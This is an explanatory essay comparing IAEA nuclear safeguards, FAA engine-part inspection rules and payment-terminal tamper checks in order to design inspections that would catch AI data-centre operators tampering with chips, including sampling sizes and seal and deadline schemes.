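IAEA inspectors check that governments don't secretly take nuclear material from civilian plants for weapons. A 1980s IAEA booklet describes the agency's routine at light-water reactors, the type it had the most experience with. These reactors ran for 12 to 18 months and then shut down for about six weeks. Staff opened the reactor vessel, replaced between a fifth and a third of the fuel, and usually rearranged the rest.

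At nuclear reactors, inspectors checked the fuel inventory after refueling but before staff closed the vessel, so they saw the core as it would be for the next cycle. Afterward, a seal on the reactor's shield would show if anyone had opened the shield, and cameras monitored the pond that held the used fuel. A later IAEA guide for reactor designers still describes a yearly inventory check, generally during a shutdown.

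The operator chooses the date of the shutdown but can't put it off forever, because the reactor needs fuel. If a reactor ran for more than a year without refueling, inspectors checked its core separately once it shut down.

The operator gives an itemized list to the inspectors, who count the fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), read their serial numbers, and measure a random sample to detect dummies. The inspectors also look for false records and for uranium hidden in the core to make plutonium. An operator might borrow fuel from another plant for the day of the inspection, so the IAEA sometimes inspects both plants at once.

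The IAEA doesn't consider the serial number on a fuel assembly reliable if staff can easily take the assembly apart and exchange its rods. A serial number on a chip's circuit board has the same weakness.

The main goal is to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount someone might be able to make a bomb from. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. How soon inspectors need to detect a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. In its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022) estimates that this would take one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to 12 months for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary fresh fuel. The booklet's detection goals were three months for the plutonium and 12 months for the uranium.

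Inspecting only at refueling, every 12 to 18 months, would be too infrequent to meet the three-month goal. Inspectors therefore made about three shorter visits a year, mainly to maintain the cameras and check their recordings. A typical reactor needed 14 to 16 person-days of inspection a year, including five to eight for the inventory check. The legal maximum was 50 person-days. Fuel assemblies are large and easy to count, which keeps the work manageable. The IAEA says an inventory check at a large nuclear facility can occupy up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days.

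### Surprise visits

IAEA inspectors normally have to give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to plants with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice for others. But the standard agreement also lets the IAEA make some routine inspections without notice as a supplementary measure, following "the principle of random sampling".

The glossary also describes short-notice random inspections, which the IAEA developed for factories that make nuclear fuel. The operator sends its operating data to a "mailbox" in nearly real time, so it has already declared its figures when it learns that an inspector is coming. This is similar to committing to a chip inventory before a fleet-wide draw. The inspections are meant to cover all transfers of material within the country and make borrowing harder. The guide for reactor designers adds that random visits let the IAEA use its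 resources better without making its checks less effective.

The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. If D of N items are defective and β is the accepted chance of missing them all, the sample size is:

N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

For the example fleet, with 1,000 tampered chips among 100,000, a 90% chance of detection requires:

100,000 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/1,000</sup>) ≈ 230 chips

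A 50% chance of finding at least one tampered chip requires examining 70 chips, and a 20% chance requires 23. These figures assume that the examination never misses a tampered chip. Even the IAEA's "high" level is less demanding than a 95% chance, which requires 300 chips.

It is hard to say how well any of this works. According to the booklet, the share of diversions detected is a poor measure because effective safeguards discourage states from attempting diversion. The nuclear precedent is good evidence that states will accept inspections during maintenance, but weaker evidence that the inspections would catch a state determined to cheat.

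### Reactors that never open

When the IAEA wrote its booklet, about 30 of the power reactors it inspected, including Canadian-designed CANDU reactors, used machines to replace small bundles of fuel without shutting down. Inspectors couldn't reach the core or seal the vessel at these reactors.

The IAEA instead used automatic counters to record the bundles leaving the reactor, and cameras to follow them to the storage pond. Whitlock (2024) traces this approach to the late 1970s and explains that CANDU's designers built the instruments into the standard plant.

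An AI data center is more like a CANDU reactor than a light-water reactor, because staff replace a few parts at a time while everything else keeps running. The CANDU approach supports recording every chip that leaves rather than relying on repairs to inspect the fleet. But unlike fuel, which wears out and has to leave the reactor, a tampered chip may keep working until the operator replaces the whole fleet.

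Inspectors can also lose access when equipment needs less maintenance. SCK CEN, the Belgian nuclear research center, raises this problem in *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, which proposes research on reactors that could run for ten years without refueling. Existing inspection methods mostly assume refueling every year or two. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs pose a similar problem because they can repair more of their own faults.

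### Engines in the shop

On July 6, 1996, an engine on Delta Air Lines Flight 1288 broke apart as the plane began its takeoff from Pensacola, Florida. Debris from the fan hub, the titanium disk that holds the fan blades, tore through the cabin. Two passengers died and two were seriously injured, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Uncontained Engine Failure Delta Air Lines Flight 1288 McDonnell Douglas MD-88, N927DA*.

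The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) case history *McDonnell Douglas MD-88* traces an engine hub's failure to a hole that a supplier had drilled badly. A crack started growing there almost as soon as the hub entered service, and the hub broke after 13,835 flight cycles. The FAA had approved this type of hub for 20,000 cycles and required no inspection unless someone removed it from the engine.

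Delta had inspected this hub with a fluorescent dye that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light, but missed the crack. FAA reviewers later concluded that an inspection should find a crack of that length, 1.36 inches, more than 95% of the time. They also found contaminated solvent in Delta's workshop and saw an inspector smear the surface of a part before examining it.

Investigators suggested that the inspector may have dismissed a warning sign because cracks in this kind of hub were so unexpected. Chip inspectors could make the same mistake after examining thousands of unaltered chips. The NTSB called for tests of how well inspectors find defects on representative parts. A similar test for chip inspectors would be to slip altered chips into the returns.

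Delta also explained that it had chosen its method to find wear and damage from use, because the rules assumed that new parts had no defects. It would have used another technique if told to expect existing damage. NVIDIA's failure analysis lab might miss tampering for the same reason.

### Inspection at every disassembly, with a deadline

After the accident, the FAA stopped assuming that critical engine parts arrive free of defects. Its orders, called airworthiness directives, now list these parts for each type of engine and require an enhanced inspection every time a listed part has been separated from the rest of the engine, known as a "piece-part opportunity".

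The FAA updated these requirements in 2011 for the engine family involved in the Delta accident. The accident was not the only reason for the directives covering other engines. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney PW2000 Series Turbofan Engines* (2005) attributes its inspections to a wider study of engine failures in service.

There is some evidence that shop inspections find dangerous parts. In a separate directive, the FAA ordered an inspection of one type of turbine disk whenever mechanics separate the turbine section from the engine. The FAA cited seven disks that had broken apart and eight cracked disks that shops had found. Shops had therefore caught about half of the known cases, though the number of undetected cracks is unknown.

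The method works because airlines want to find the cracks. An airline may prefer to delay an expensive repair, but it gains nothing by hiding a crack from its own mechanics and flying with it. It also doesn't know which parts are cracked, so it can't easily keep them out of the shop. Mechanics examine every listed part they remove, so random selection would add little.

Some engines, however, stay out of the shop for a long time. After the Delta accident, the NTSB recommended that critical titanium parts with at least two years in service be inspected at the next shop visit or within two years, whichever came first. PolicyRisk's *FAA Discovers Jet Engine Parts Have Shorter Lifespans Than Expected* describes a 2025 directive that similarly requires inspection when a part is next exposed or before it reaches a set number of cycles. For the longer term, the NTSB wanted inspections frequent enough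 to give a second chance to find a missed crack before the part failed.

Regulators also have to choose a trigger they can track. In a 2026 case, United Airlines objected to a proposed rule to replace a compressor blade when it was next exposed, because airlines struggle to track that date. AeroCorner's *The FAA Is Ordering V2500 Operators to Replace a Compressor Blade* reports that the FAA instead tied the replacement to the engine's next shop visit. For chips, opening a support case or shipping a replacement would be a better trigger than the moment a technician first suspects a fault, because both leave a record with the vendor.

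### Payment terminals

Criminals tamper with card terminals, or swap them for altered ones, to steal card details. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for the payment card industry, treats repairs as an opportunity for this kind of attack.

A business that sends a payment terminal away for repair should use a trackable delivery service and tell the repair company to expect it, according to guidance from the PCI Security Standards Council (2015) on an early version of its encryption standard. The recipient should check that nobody has tampered with the bag. They should also check that it is the same bag the business sent, because a thief could open the original and put the terminal in a new one.

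The industry's general security standard adds checks at the business itself. According to the text reproduced in WithPCI's *Training is provided for personnel in POI environments*, staff must learn to verify the identity of anyone claiming to be there to repair a terminal, and they need procedures to ensure that nobody installs, replaces or returns a device without verification.

Each business must keep a list of its terminals, with their models, locations and serial numbers, and an assessor compares the list with the terminals on site (WithPCI's *An up-to-date list of POI devices is maintained*). The business must also periodically inspect all of its terminals, not just a sample (Securitm, another site that reproduces the standard). Signs of tampering include unexpected cables, changed security labels and a casing of a different color (WithPCI).

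These inspections can be quick. GVSU, a university in Michigan, requires staff to look over each terminal daily and compare its identification number with the inventory. That number is usually on a sticker. Checking it may be enough against a careless thief, but it would not stop the label swapping alleged in the Supermicro case. A GPU is also much harder to inspect because it sits under a heatsink inside a server.

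The terminal rules depend on the business keeping an honest list. The business has good reason to do so because it is the victim of the crime, but an AI operator that has altered its own chips does not have that reason.

The rules would be more useful for protecting an operator from other people. If an inspector returns a chip, the operator could check the bag, the serial number and the chip itself before reinstalling it. That might ease the fear that a foreign inspector had altered it. The same checks could find tampering by a carrier or an independent repair shop.

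### What would carry over to chips

Refueling is hard to avoid and exposes the whole core, while a chip repair exposes only a part that the operator chooses to hand over. The closest data center equivalent to refueling is probably routine maintenance like Meta's, which eventually reaches every server.

Seals could make repairs more like refueling. An inspector would examine a server's eight chips, seal the case, and require a witness whenever anyone opened it. If chips in the example fleet fail independently at 4% a year, about 28% of the servers will have at least one failure in a year. Witnesses would then attend the opening of about 3,500 servers, which hold 28,000 chips, and the operator could not quietly replace a failed chip from its spares.

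Someone would have to examine every server before sealing it, though for new servers this could happen at the factory. Technicians also open servers to replace fans and memory, so inspectors would have to witness more openings. A broken seal would not always mean cheating. When the IAEA loses track of fuel because a camera or seal has failed, it checks the inventory again, and the booklet estimates that this takes two to three person-days for a light-water reactor. Chip inspectors could respond to a broken seal by examining all eight chips again.

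Aviation's inspection deadline is harder to apply to individual chips. If every chip in the example fleet needed an inspection within four years, about 85% would reach the deadline without failing, so inspectors would have to remove about 21,000 working chips a year, compared with 300 in a random draw.

A deadline for servers would be more practical. For example, an outsider might have to see inside every server at least once every five years. About 2,500 servers in the example fleet would go that long without a chip failure, so about 500 a year would need a special visit. The operator could no longer keep outsiders away from its tampered servers. The inspector could take one chip from each server visited.

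Five years is too long to wait if inspectors want to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes. The IAEA sets its detection goals by how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into weapon parts, and chip inspectors could base theirs on how long a forbidden run would take. If a run would take three months, neither repairs nor a server deadline would be reliable enough, and inspectors would also need to make frequent random draws for inspection.
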